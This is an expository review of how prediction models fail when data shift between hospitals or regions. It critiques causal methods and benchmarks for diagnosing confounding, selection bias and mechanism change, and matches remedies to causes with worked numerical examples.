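Researchers can detect some causal structures only by recording the value a person would have had anyway and then setting a new one. Suppose that income affects who has a bank account, and that having an account makes it easier to get a phone. Researchers who either observe accounts or assign them, but never do both to the same person, cannot tell whether income also affects phone ownership directly. They can tell if they note who already has an account, assign accounts at random, and then compare the people they reach by phone in the two assigned groups. If the share who already had an account differs between the groups, income affects phone ownership directly.

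In the marker example, a trial at the training hospital could set patients' markers and follow everyone. Assume that in the infection and selection stories the marker itself causes whatever association remains after accounting for the infection or the filter. The four explanations then predict these risks of disease:

| Explanation | Marker set to high | Marker set to normal |
|---|---|---|
| Marker causes disease, second hospital has a protective drug | 0.80 | 0.20 |
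| Hidden infection | 0.70 | 0.24 |
| Filtered records | 0.50 | 0.059 |
| Disease releases the marker | 0.50 | 0.50 |

No ethics committee would let doctors raise a harmful marker, but lowering it would be enough. A trial with a few dozen patients would distinguish most of these predictions, although telling 0.20 from 0.24 would take about 800.

### Which mechanisms move together

When experiments are impossible, data from many environments can partly replace them if the data cover many variables. *Identifying Structural Biases from Causal Mechanism Shifts* (Praharsh Nanavati, Jilles Vreeken and David Kaltenpoth, June 2026) examines which variables' observed mechanisms change together. A variable's observed mechanism is its distribution given its measured direct causes in the recorded data.

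Suppose that half of all people smoke, and that smoking raises a marker, which is high in 80% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers. If an unmeasured infection that also raises the marker becomes more common, both percentages rise, but half of all people still smoke. If instead a clinic discards three quarters of the records with a normal marker, the marker is high in 94% of the recorded smokers and 50% of the recorded non-smokers, and smokers make up 68% of the records instead of half.

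Their theorem generalizes this to causal graphs with exactly one hidden variable and two environments that differ only in that variable's mechanism. If the hidden variable is a confounder, the observed mechanisms that change are those of its children, the variables it causes directly. If it is a selection variable, they are those of its ancestors, the variables that influence selection directly or through others. The theorem covers distributions whose densities are analytic functions of their parameters (a strong form of smoothness), and it requires that the mechanism of each child or ancestor changes for at least one parameter setting. The result then holds for all settings except a set of measure zero.

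The proof first shows that variables outside the set never change. A confounder reaches its more distant descendants only through measured causes, which the observed mechanism already takes into account, and a variable that has no influence on selection is independent of it once we know the variable's causes. For a variable inside the set, the size of the change is an analytic function of the parameters, so it is either zero for all parameter values or nonzero for almost all of them.

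In this scheme, a changed mechanism is a shift in one variable alone, and so is a changed base rate if the graph's arrows point the right way. If a disease causes a marker but the team has drawn the arrow from marker to disease, an outbreak appears to change two mechanisms at once.

To tell children from ancestors, Nanavati and colleagues define the ancestral coverage of a set A of variables that shift together:

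coverage(A) = number of variables in A / number of variables in A or among their ancestors

Selection always gives a coverage of 1, because every ancestor of an affected variable is affected too. A confounder usually gives less. In a random graph of d variables with probability p of an arrow between any two, they calculate that a confounder that affects k variables gives a coverage of 1 with probability at most e^(−pk(d−k)/2). For three affected variables out of 13 and p = 0.3, this bound is 1.1%.

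This bound is too optimistic, because the proof treats the directions of the arrows as independent. In a graph without loops the variables have a causal order, and the affected ones may come first. Averaging over all orders gives 3.3% in the same example. With two affected variables out of three, the average is 73%, so coverage is a poor guide in small graphs.

### The STRUBI algorithm

Nanavati and colleagues turn the theorem into an algorithm called STRUBI, which needs the data from each environment and a causal graph of the measured variables:

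1. For each variable and each pair of environments, test whether the observed mechanism differs.
2. For each variable, group the environments in which its mechanism is the same.
3. Compare the groupings of every two variables by adjusted mutual information, which is 1 for identical groupings and averages 0 for unrelated ones. Link variables with similar groupings into sets.
4. If a set's average score is below 0.1, label it unbiased. Otherwise, label it selection bias if its coverage is at least 0.6, and confounding if it is lower.

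The values 0.1 and 0.6 come from a search on simulated data. The best coverage threshold rose with the amount of data, from 0.46 with 100 cases per environment to 0.48 with 200, 0.60 with 500 and 0.71 with 1,000. Some shifts go undetected in small samples, which lowers the measured coverage under selection. For a team with 1,000 cases from each hospital, 0.6 may be too low.

The main simulations used random graphs of 3 to 13 measured variables, with twice as many environments as variables and 500 cases per environment. To create selection, the researchers kept only cases in which a hidden common effect was above its 85th percentile. STRUBI classified every bias correctly when it was given the true groupings of environments, as the theory predicts. When it estimated the groupings, it did about as well with a graph learned from the data as with the true graph, and it beat five existing methods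 by a wide margin.

The simulations favored the method in two ways. Hidden mechanisms shifted four times as often as measured ones, and performance fell as the measured ones shifted more. The researchers also chose the confounded variables to avoid sets that contain all their own ancestors, which are the sets that coverage misclassifies as selection.

The real-data test used measurements of eleven proteins and lipids in human immune cells under various drug treatments. To create a hidden confounder, Nanavati and colleagues deleted the protein PKC from the data. STRUBI detected the confounding and found three of PKC's four direct effects, plus two indirect ones. To create selection, they kept only cells with PKC above its 80th percentile and then deleted PKC from the data. STRUBI detected the selection and, by their count, found six of PKC's eight ancestors. It also listed three other proteins,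 which they consider at least partly right based on a different published graph.

The count of eight is puzzling because at most six variables can be ancestors of PKC. There are ten variables besides PKC, but four are its direct effects, and they could be ancestors too only if the graph had loops, which the theory excludes. The two labels are still encouraging, but they come from one protein in one data set, with biases that the researchers introduced themselves.

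The method also rests on strong assumptions. Each mechanism must differ between two environments less than half the time, and independently of the others, so that repeated joint shifts point to a shared hidden variable. Each affected set must have only one such variable. The selection rule must vary between environments, because a rule that is the same everywhere produces no shift of its own. A team also needs a reasonable causal graph and outcome data from many environments, but a hospital importing a model may have data from only two.

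### When there is only X and Y

The coverage rule fails in the simplest prediction problem. Suppose X causes Y, and an unmeasured infection causes both. When the infection becomes more or less common, P(X) and P(Y|X) both change, so the affected set is {X, Y}. X and Y have no other measured ancestors, so the coverage is 2/2 = 1, and STRUBI labels the set as selection bias even though a confounder caused the shift. It would give the same label for any infection rate and any amount of data.

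The paper's minimality result counts arrows, and a filter on Y needs fewer than a hidden common cause. The result covers any affected set that contains all its ancestors and at least one cause and its effect. For such a set, the explanation with the fewest arrows is a selection variable that depends on the variables at the end of the causal chain, but it need not be the true one. So when X and Y are the only variables, the label "selection" just means that X and Y shift together.

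Measuring a cause of X, such as age, should help distinguish selection from confounding. If the age distribution stays the same while X and Y shift, the theorem rules out selection on X or Y, which would have shifted age too. STRUBI would still report selection, because two of the three variables shifted and this coverage of 2/3 is above its threshold of 0.6. It would report confounding if a second unaffected ancestor were measured, which lowers the coverage to 2/4, or if the 0.71 threshold for larger samples applied. A team would do better to check directly whether the distributions of X's ancestors changed.

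*Detecting and Measuring Confounding Using Causal Mechanism Shifts* leads to the opposite conclusion on the same data. It also treats joint shifts as a sign of a hidden variable, but its model has no selection variable, so it would count a change in the selection filter as confounding.

### A test for hidden confounding

*Detecting Hidden Confounding In Observational Data Using Multiple Environments* (Karlsson and Krijthe, 2022) takes a different approach, comparing pairs of people from the same environment. In the dementia example, 65% of patients on donepezil became severe at the conservative clinic and 36% at the early-prescribing one, because unmeasured neurodegeneration influenced both the prescription and the outcome. If there were many clinics, half of each type, we could pick a patient who takes the drug and then a second patient from the same clinic. If the second also takes it,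 the clinic is probably an early prescriber, and the first patient's risk of becoming severe is 40%. If the second doesn't, the first patient's risk is 54%.

One patient's prescription can help predict dementia in another patient at the same clinic, even though it has no effect on that patient. The prescription is evidence of the clinic's policy, and the policy changes what a prescription indicates about hidden neurodegeneration. Karlsson and Krijthe prove, by checking all 40 possible graphs of the four variables, that under their assumptions this link remains after accounting for the second patient's own treatment and both patients' measured confounders if and only if a hidden confounder exists.

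The test also allows the clinics to differ in how the disease progresses, as long as those differences are independent of prescribing habits. With only two clinics, any difference in outcomes would coincide with the difference in prescribing, so the test needs many environments. In a simulation with 500 environments and no confounding, its false alarm rate stayed at the intended 5%. A simpler test, which checks whether outcomes differ between environments at the same treatment, gave more false alarms as the outcome's mechanism varied more.

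If clinics that prescribe more also give better care, the mechanisms are not independent and the test can wrongly indicate a confounder. It can also miss a real one. In a linear model, for instance, the link between mechanisms vanishes if the hidden cause and the other influences on treatment vary between clinics in the same proportion as they do within them.

Selection can also cause false alarms. Suppose treatment and outcome both affect who gets recorded, and some clinics filter more strictly than others. A strict filter distorts the mix of both treatments and outcomes in a clinic's records, so one patient's treatment carries information about the filter, and therefore about another patient's recorded outcome in the same clinic. This link appears even without a hidden confounder.

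A fixed filter can still cause this problem if the outcome's mechanism varies, although Karlsson and Krijthe say it does not. Suppose every clinic treats half its patients, the treatment does nothing, and the records include only patients who were treated or relapsed. Half the clinics have a relapse rate of 20% and half have 60%. Treated patients make up 83% of the records where the relapse rate is lower and 63% where it is higher. A recorded, treated patient therefore has a 34% risk of relapse if a second recorded patient from the same clinic was treated and 45% if not, although there is no hidden confounder and the filter is the same everywhere.

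Even a correct positive result shows only that a hidden common cause exists, not that it became more or less common. In the dementia example, neurodegeneration was equally common at both clinics, but the prescribing policy changed.

### Measuring the shift without naming its cause

Other methods measure how much of the difference between two data sets lies in P(Y|X). *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators* (Oda, 2026) proposes a statistic called the conditional Jensen–Shannon discrepancy (CJSD). A team pools equal numbers of cases from two hospitals and trains two classifiers to predict which hospital each case came from, one using only X and the other using X and Y. CJSD is the amount by which adding Y reduces the error on new cases, measured by cross-entropy, which penalises confident wrong predictions. It estimates I(Y;E|X), the same measure of the shift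 in P(Y|X) that Reddy and colleagues used, with the hospital as the environment E. If P(Y|X) is the same at both hospitals, CJSD is zero, however much their inputs differ.

In the marker example, CJSD is 0.049 bits out of a possible 1 whether the cause is a drug, an infection, a filter or an outbreak, because all four produce the same tables and CJSD depends only on the tables. Oda calls this component "mechanism change", but in the infection case every mechanism that links infection, marker and disease stays the same.

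CJSD works well as a measure of how much P(Y|X) has changed. Oda compared ten measures on 202 pairs of data sets, and only CJSD and another estimator of the same quantity perfectly separated changes in P(Y|X) from changes in P(X). Oda also imitated a new annotation guideline by swapping two easily confused labels in a region containing 22% of the cases. CJSD clearly detected the swap, even though the inputs were unchanged. Someone would still have to read the guidelines or relabel some cases to learn that a guideline was responsible.

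A value near zero is ambiguous when the hospitals have very different patients. The total information about the hospital cannot exceed 1 bit, so if X already identifies the hospital almost perfectly, Y can add almost nothing. Oda recommends postponing the decision in such cases rather than concluding that P(Y|X) is unchanged.

Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, note that the usual definitions of a shift in P(Y|X) are not well defined for values of X that occur in only one data set. They match each case to nearby cases in the other data set and compare the outcomes. This always gives a value, but the value can be positive even when P(Y|X) is the same in both. If risk rises by one percentage point per year of age, and one hospital treats people in their forties while the other treats people in their fifties, the matched patients differ in age by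 about ten years on average. The measured shift is then about 0.10, even though risk depends on age in the same way at both hospitals.

Statistics of this kind become evidence about causes when a team adds a candidate cause to the inputs. With the result of an infection test as an input to both classifiers, for example, CJSD should fall from 0.049 to zero if the infection explains the shift, and stay at 0.049 if the infection is unrelated to the marker and the disease. The candidate has to come before the outcome. A record of treatment for the disease would also reduce CJSD, because it shows who is ill, whatever made the two hospitals differ.

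## What real data show about causes and remedies

In *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied how much P(Y|X) shifts matter in practice by training models in one place and testing them in another. Their benchmark, WhyShift, uses public records about incomes, health insurance, house moves, road accidents and taxi rides. When accuracy falls between two US states, the mix of people and P(Y|X) have usually both changed, so they had to estimate how much of the drop came from each.

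They used a method from Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*. It relies on an artificial shared population, made up of inputs that are common in both places. If p(x) and q(x) are the frequencies of input x in the old and new places, its frequency in the shared population is proportional to

p(x) q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

This is zero wherever either place has no cases, because the data there offer nothing to compare. The method then moves from the old place to the new one in three steps:

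1. Change the inputs from the old mix to the shared mix, keeping the old P(Y|X).
2. Replace the old P(Y|X) with the new one, keeping the shared mix.
3. Change the inputs from the shared mix to the new mix, keeping the new P(Y|X).

The change in error at step 2 is due to the shift in P(Y|X), and the changes at steps 1 and 3 are due to the shift in P(X).

Suppose a model that predicts high or low income is wrong about 10% of office workers and 20% of farm workers in its home state, and about 30% and 20% in a new state. Office workers are 80% of the people in the home state and 40% in the new one, so the overall error rises from 12% to 24%. To separate the causes, we can compare the two states' error rates on a shared population that is 64% office workers. Moving from the home population to the shared one raises the error from 12% to 13.6%. Switching to the new state's error rates raises it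 to 26.4%, and moving to the new state's population lowers it to 24%. The shift in P(Y|X) therefore adds 12.8 points, and the change in inputs subtracts 0.8.

Wang and colleagues found 169 pairs of places where accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points. They write in one passage that P(Y|X) shifts accounted for over half of the loss in 87.2% of these pairs, and in another that they did so in 80%. The lower figure looks more reliable because it corresponds to 135 pairs, while no whole number of pairs gives 87.2%. In an August 2025 revision covering eight data sets, 172 pairs and 45 training methods, they again find that P(Y|X) shifts are the most common kind.

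This is good evidence that reweighting the inputs would not repair most large losses in such data, but weaker evidence about deployments in general. Many of the pairs are US states in one census survey, where everybody answers the same questions, so changes in equipment or definitions hardly arise. The income task also has only nine inputs, so anything else that affects income and differs between states, such as local industries, counts as a shift in P(Y|X). Among the seven settings that Wang and colleagues chose for closer study, changed inputs mattered more than changes in P(Y|X) in only two: health insurance in New York in 2010 and 2017, and an artificial pair made by resampling Californians by age.

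*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* reports that accuracy on the training distribution and the change in the outcome's frequency together explain 99% of the variance in accuracy on shifted data. This doesn't mean that changed base rates are the usual cause, because P(Y) fell from 50% to 20% under all four explanations in the marker example. Accuracy also depends on P(Y) directly, since a model that always predicts "no" is right exactly as often as the outcome is absent.

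### English in Puerto Rico

The most detailed case in WhyShift is a model that predicts whether someone earns at least $50,000 a year. Wang and colleagues trained it in California and tested it in Puerto Rico, where it did much worse, mainly because P(Y|X) differed. They used a small decision tree to describe the people for whom the relationship between the inputs and income differed most between the two places. These were mostly graduates in business, management and education.

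Such jobs usually need good communication, and Puerto Ricans mainly speak Spanish. The data set had no column for English proficiency, but the census survey behind it did, so Wang and colleagues added it. The drop in accuracy shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1, and the improvement came from the P(Y|X) part. All 22 algorithms they tried did better in Puerto Rico with the new column. When they repeated the test with South Dakota instead, the column made no significant difference.

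Wang and colleagues call this a heuristic vignette and suggest that people with the same inputs and the same English proficiency have similar incomes in both places. English proficiency would then be a hidden cause of income that is less common in Puerto Rico. However, the gain in accuracy does not show that this is true.

Imagine graduates in office jobs, 90% of whom speak fluent English in California and 20% in Puerto Rico. In California, 70% of the fluent graduates and 30% of the others earn $50,000. A model without the language column predicts a high income for all of them, and a model with it predicts a high income only for the fluent ones. Now consider two versions of Puerto Rico:

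| | Fluent graduates with a high income | Other graduates with a high income | Accuracy without the column | Accuracy with the column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English pays as it does in California | 70% | 30% | 38% | 70% |
| Wages are lower for everyone | 30% | 30% | 30% | 62% |

The English column adds 32 points in both versions, although English makes no difference to income in the second. It helps there because limited English suggests that someone lives in Puerto Rico. The South Dakota result doesn't distinguish the two versions either. If few South Dakotans have limited English, the column would neither explain a shift there nor help identify who lives there. The incomes of Puerto Ricans who are fluent in English would distinguish the versions, since 70% of them have a high income in one and 30% in the other.

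Knowing which people a shift affected was useful even when its cause was unknown. Wang and colleagues added labelled data on 250 Puerto Ricans to the training set, chosen at random from either the whole population or the affected group. Labels from the affected group improved accuracy more for the five kinds of model they tried. Selecting people by X alone does not distort the risks that the model learns. They describe the result as preliminary, but it suggests that a team with a small budget should first find out where the old model's risks are wrong.

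### Should a model use only causes?

English proficiency can improve a prediction of income whether or not it causes income. Causal theory seems to advise against using inputs that may not be causes, since a model built on all the direct causes keeps working as long as the outcome's mechanism stays the same. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested this advice on 16 real tasks, including predicting diabetes, voting and deaths in hospital.

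The researchers used published research to sort the inputs. For diabetes, they counted education and past smoking as causes and high blood pressure as an effect. They counted obesity as only arguably causal, because insulin treatment can also make people gain weight. They then trained models on the causal inputs, on the causal and arguably causal inputs together, and on all the inputs.

On all 16 tasks, the models that used all the inputs were the most accurate, within the margin of error, in both the training environments and new ones. They generally lost no more accuracy in new environments than the causal models did. On the five tasks where some inputs were effects of the outcome, adding these to the causal inputs always improved accuracy in new environments. Methods that search for invariant relationships, such as IRM, did no better than ordinary training on the causal and arguably causal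 inputs.

Nastl and Hardt also tried removing one causal input at a time, and drew 500 random subsets of the inputs for each task. Subsets beat the full set only on ASSISTments, where the task is to predict whether a student will answer a question correctly. The subsets that did better all left out the skill the question tests, which is surely a cause of the answer.

Researchers disagree about why the causal inputs did so badly. One reason is that the causal models had few inputs. For the two intensive-care tasks, Nastl and Hardt counted only 5 of 7,491 inputs as causal, and on 7 of the 16 tasks the causal models often essentially predicted the most common answer. The theory also requires the inputs to include all the direct causes of the outcome, and no survey records every cause of unemployment.

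Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, looked at the three tasks with the largest gaps and found that many of the supposedly causal inputs had the least stable relationship with the outcome. Birthplace and race shifted a great deal in the income task, for example, while many non-causal inputs hardly shifted at all. Machlanski and colleagues conclude that Nastl and Hardt either misclassified some inputs or were missing hidden confounders. There is a third possibility. The share of people with a high income at each birthplace can differ between states because schooling or jobs differ, even if the full mechanism that sets incomes is the same. (Reddy and colleagues also blame hidden confounders, but the shifts they measured have other possible causes.)

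Another explanation is that the shifts were too small for causal models to show their advantage. Machlanski and colleagues illustrate this with a simulation:

y = ax + s·br + noise

Here x is the causal input, r stands for the other inputs, and s is 1 in the training data. When s was still 1 in the test data, the model with all the inputs did better, and when s changed to −1, the model with only x did better. We can work out where the advantage switches. If r is a single input, independent of x, and r and the noise both have variance 1, the expected squared errors are

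all inputs: 1 + (1 − s)²b²

only x: 1 + s²b²

These are equal at s = 1/2. So r's relationship with the outcome has to lose more than half its strength before it pays to leave r out, no matter how strong it was to begin with. Nastl and Hardt reached a similar conclusion from simulations of their own. (Read as a structural equation, the formula makes r a cause of y whose effect changes, but the comparison of errors doesn't depend on that reading.)

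Large changes do occur when somebody takes control of an input. *Can predictive models be used for causal inference?* (2023) describes models trained on an observational study to predict lung cancer. A model with all the inputs, including a collider, did slightly better than one without the collider on another observational study, but worse in a randomised trial, where researchers decide who gets which exposure.

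Nastl and Hardt explain that if every environment is a positive reweighting of every other, the best possible classifier in one is also the best in the others. This is too strong as stated. Any two tables without empty cells are positive reweightings of each other, yet their best classifiers can differ. For example, the best guess for a patient with a high marker changes from diseased to healthy when only 10% of a hospital's patients have the disease. The claim holds if the weights depend only on the inputs, but then P(Y|X) has not shifted. Still, many shifts in P(Y|X) leave the most accurate classifier unchanged, because the best yes-or-no guess changes only when a risk crosses 50%.

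The small-shift explanation is the best supported, since it follows from simple arithmetic and agrees with both sets of simulations. It suggests using every input by default and dropping one only when there is a specific reason to expect its relationship with the outcome to change a lot. The donepezil prescription is a good example, because clinics' prescribing policies can differ widely.

### Newer models and benchmarks

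Recent benchmarks test whether newer kinds of model handle shifts better. *Beyond IID* (2026) introduces BeyondArena, which compares 11 models on 142 data sets. Some tests split the data at random, some train models on earlier data and test them on later data, and others hold out whole groups from training, such as a hospital or country.

Tabular foundation models did best on small data sets with random splits and remained competitive on the time-based tests with up to 100,000 training rows. On the held-out groups, older tree-based models and neural networks trained from scratch did better. This test is the most like moving a model to a new hospital, so the result is a reason not to assume that pretraining on millions of tables solves the problem. The paper's affiliations include Prior Labs, a company that makes one of the foundation models, so the result is unlikely to be self-serving.

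*TabReD* (Yandex, 2025) gives a similar warning for shifts over time. Its eight data sets, drawn from Yandex's own systems and Kaggle competitions, are all split by date, and methods that succeed on standard benchmarks may do worse on them. *TabFSBench* (Cheng, Jia and colleagues, 2025) studies a different problem, in which the set of available inputs changes, as when a new hospital doesn't record BMI. None of these benchmarks is designed to identify why accuracy falls. At a hospital the model has never seen, the cause might be a new monitor, a hidden infection or incomplete records, but the score would show only the size of the drop.

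It is also possible that a shift has no single cause worth naming. Jin and Rothenhäusler (2026), in *Augmented Inverse Hybrid Weighting*, point to studies in which sites still differed after researchers had adjusted for the measured inputs, and the remaining differences had no consistent direction. They model these differences as the sum of many small accidents, such as local referral habits, which make each kind of case slightly more or less common at random. The gap between the average outcomes in an old and a new sample then has a variance of

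(1/n_old + 1/n_new + δ²) × variance of the outcome

where the n's are the sample sizes and δ² measures how much populations differ by accident. If δ² is 0.01, even a million old cases reveal no more about the new population's average than 100 new cases would.

Reweighting old cases to imitate such accidents mostly adds noise, so Jin and Rothenhäusler reweight only for systematic differences and otherwise pool the two data sets. On three real multi-site data sets, including census data, this gave smaller errors than the weighting methods they compared it with. However, they estimate averages rather than individual risks, and they estimate δ² from the inputs alone. A new definition of the outcome would change P(Y|X) without changing the inputs, so their estimate of δ² would not reflect it.

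### Why not simply retrain?

The best argument against diagnosing why a model failed at a new hospital is that a team with enough labelled cases from that hospital can fit a new model. This argument holds if the team needs predictions only for that hospital and can quickly label many patients chosen at random. The new model will then learn the correct P(Y|X) there, whichever of the four causes was at work.

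The new model reflects the conditions when the team collected the labels, so it can fail when those conditions change. If the cause was a heart monitor that reads a few beats high, retraining fits the model to the faulty readings, and its predictions will be wrong again once someone fixes the monitor. If the cause was a winter outbreak, the model will overstate the risk in spring. Predictions for a third hospital with no outcome data have to rely on some explanation of what happened at the first two, as the marker example showed.

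Collecting enough labels can also be difficult. If about 100 cases are enough to estimate one group's risk to within ten percentage points, a model that distinguishes 50 kinds of patient needs about 5,000 labels for that precision in every group. For a disease that affects one patient in a thousand, a team would have to test about 100,000 people at random to find 100 cases. Correcting for a changed base rate requires only one number, the new base rate, and converting a monitor's readings may require no outcomes. Similarly, in Wang and colleagues' experiment with 250 labels, labels from the affected group were more useful than labels from everyone.

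Collecting more labels doesn't correct selection bias when the new labels are selected in the same way. A bank that retrains its model on its own loans still estimates the default rate only for the applicants it accepted. The new model can look well calibrated because the bank also tests it on accepted applicants.

Butler and colleagues also describe practical obstacles to retraining. Privacy rules such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation can make it hard to retrain on patients' data, partly because a model may memorise personal information. Retraining takes power, memory and time, which a clinic may not have.

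Diagnosing a shift also requires labels. Wang and colleagues needed incomes from Puerto Rico to find out whom the shift affected, and the SHIFT method needs outcomes from both environments. A sensible first step is therefore to collect a modest random sample, with outcomes, from the new place. The team can use it to measure how wrong the old model is, to refute a changed base rate as the explanation, and as training data if they decide to retrain.

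### Matching the remedy to the cause

The table shows what each remedy needs and what happens if the team has misidentified the cause. It has two rows for changed mechanisms because a change in recording and a change in the outcome itself need different remedies.

| Cause | Matching remedy | Data it needs | How it fails if the cause was misread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed mechanism: recording | Convert new readings to the old scale, or relabel old cases under the new definition | Cases measured both ways, or documents that describe the change | If an outbreak raised the readings, the conversion hides it |
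| Changed mechanism: outcome | Retrain, starting with the affected group | Labels from the new environment, chosen at random or by inputs alone | If a filter decides who gets a label, the new model learns the filter |
| Moving confounder | Measure the hidden cause, or use a proxy for it | The cause or proxy in both places, and outcomes from several environments if only a proxy is available | If a new drug lowered the risk, the model still predicts the old risk for people with the same hidden cause |
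| Selection bias | Weight cases by the inverse of their inclusion rate, or average over an unfiltered sample | The inclusion rates, or an unfiltered sample with the variables that drive inclusion | If an infection was really commoner at the training hospital, undoing an imaginary filter cuts a correct risk of 0.80 there to 0.50 |
| Changed base rate | Multiply everyone's odds by the same number | The new base rate, or unlabelled cases and the model's old error rates | If the monitor reads high, the estimated sepsis rate jumps from 10% to 41% and the predictions get worse |

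A few dozen outcomes would be enough to show that the sepsis estimate is wrong, because 41% and 10% are so far apart. But a wrong assumption about selection can go unnoticed much longer, because the cases that would contradict it may never enter the records.

### Four stages and a skin-lesion classifier

Butler and colleagues propose a four-stage procedure for thinking about these causes before a model goes into use. They present it as a guide rather than an algorithm, and expect teams to go back and forth between the stages.

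1. **Problem conceptualisation.** Clinicians and engineers choose the outcome, the inputs and the environments where the model has to work, and ask whether an important variable is missing.
2. **Causal description.** They draw a causal graph and mark which variables' mechanisms may differ between environments. They also write down anything they know about the size or form of the shift.
3. **Feasibility analysis.** They check whether enough stable information remains to make useful predictions, and whether privacy, cost and computing power allow the model to adapt after deployment.
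4. **Deployment strategies.** They choose methods that fit the graph and the constraints, and compare the candidates on data.

One case is a model that predicts from photographs of skin lesions whether a biopsy will find cancer. Doctors sometimes draw on the skin around a lesion that worries them, and such models can learn to rely on the ink in the photographs.

In the first stage the team lists the image, the biopsy result, the ink and the clinic, and in the second it draws the graph. The disease affects how the skin looks, which affects both the image and the doctor's decision to draw on the skin. The clinic's habits also affect that decision, so the mechanism that produces ink differs between clinics.

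Suppose one lesion in five is malignant at each of two clinics. Doctors at both mark 60% of malignant lesions, but doctors at the first mark 10% of benign lesions and doctors at the second mark 50%. Then 60% of marked lesions are malignant at the first clinic and 23% at the second, although the disease looks the same at both.

At the third stage, a team checks whether the skin alone carries enough information once the ink is gone. Butler and colleagues think the case is workable, partly because researchers have photographs from many sites with different markings. For the fourth stage, they suggest using an image generator to paint over the ink in the training photographs, which also shows whether the model's predictions had depended on it. The other option they suggest is to group the photographs by type of marking and train the model to ignore whatever differs between the groups.

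Both options have a drawback at the original clinic, where the ink also carried the doctor's opinion. Butler and colleagues reason through the case without running an experiment, so their analysis doesn't show whether teams that follow the procedure build better models. They also acknowledge that causal graphs are often incomplete, and that changes in workflow or professional norms may be hard to describe this way.

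Their graph contains a second problem that removing the ink would not solve. They note that the clinic may also be linked to the biopsy results through its referral and biopsy practices. A lesion has a biopsy result only if a doctor decided to sample it. If one clinic samples almost every mole and another only the most worrying ones, the same photograph will correspond to different risks in the two clinics' records. To correct that, the team would need to know how each clinic decides which moles to sample, or to follow up some of the moles that nobody sampled.
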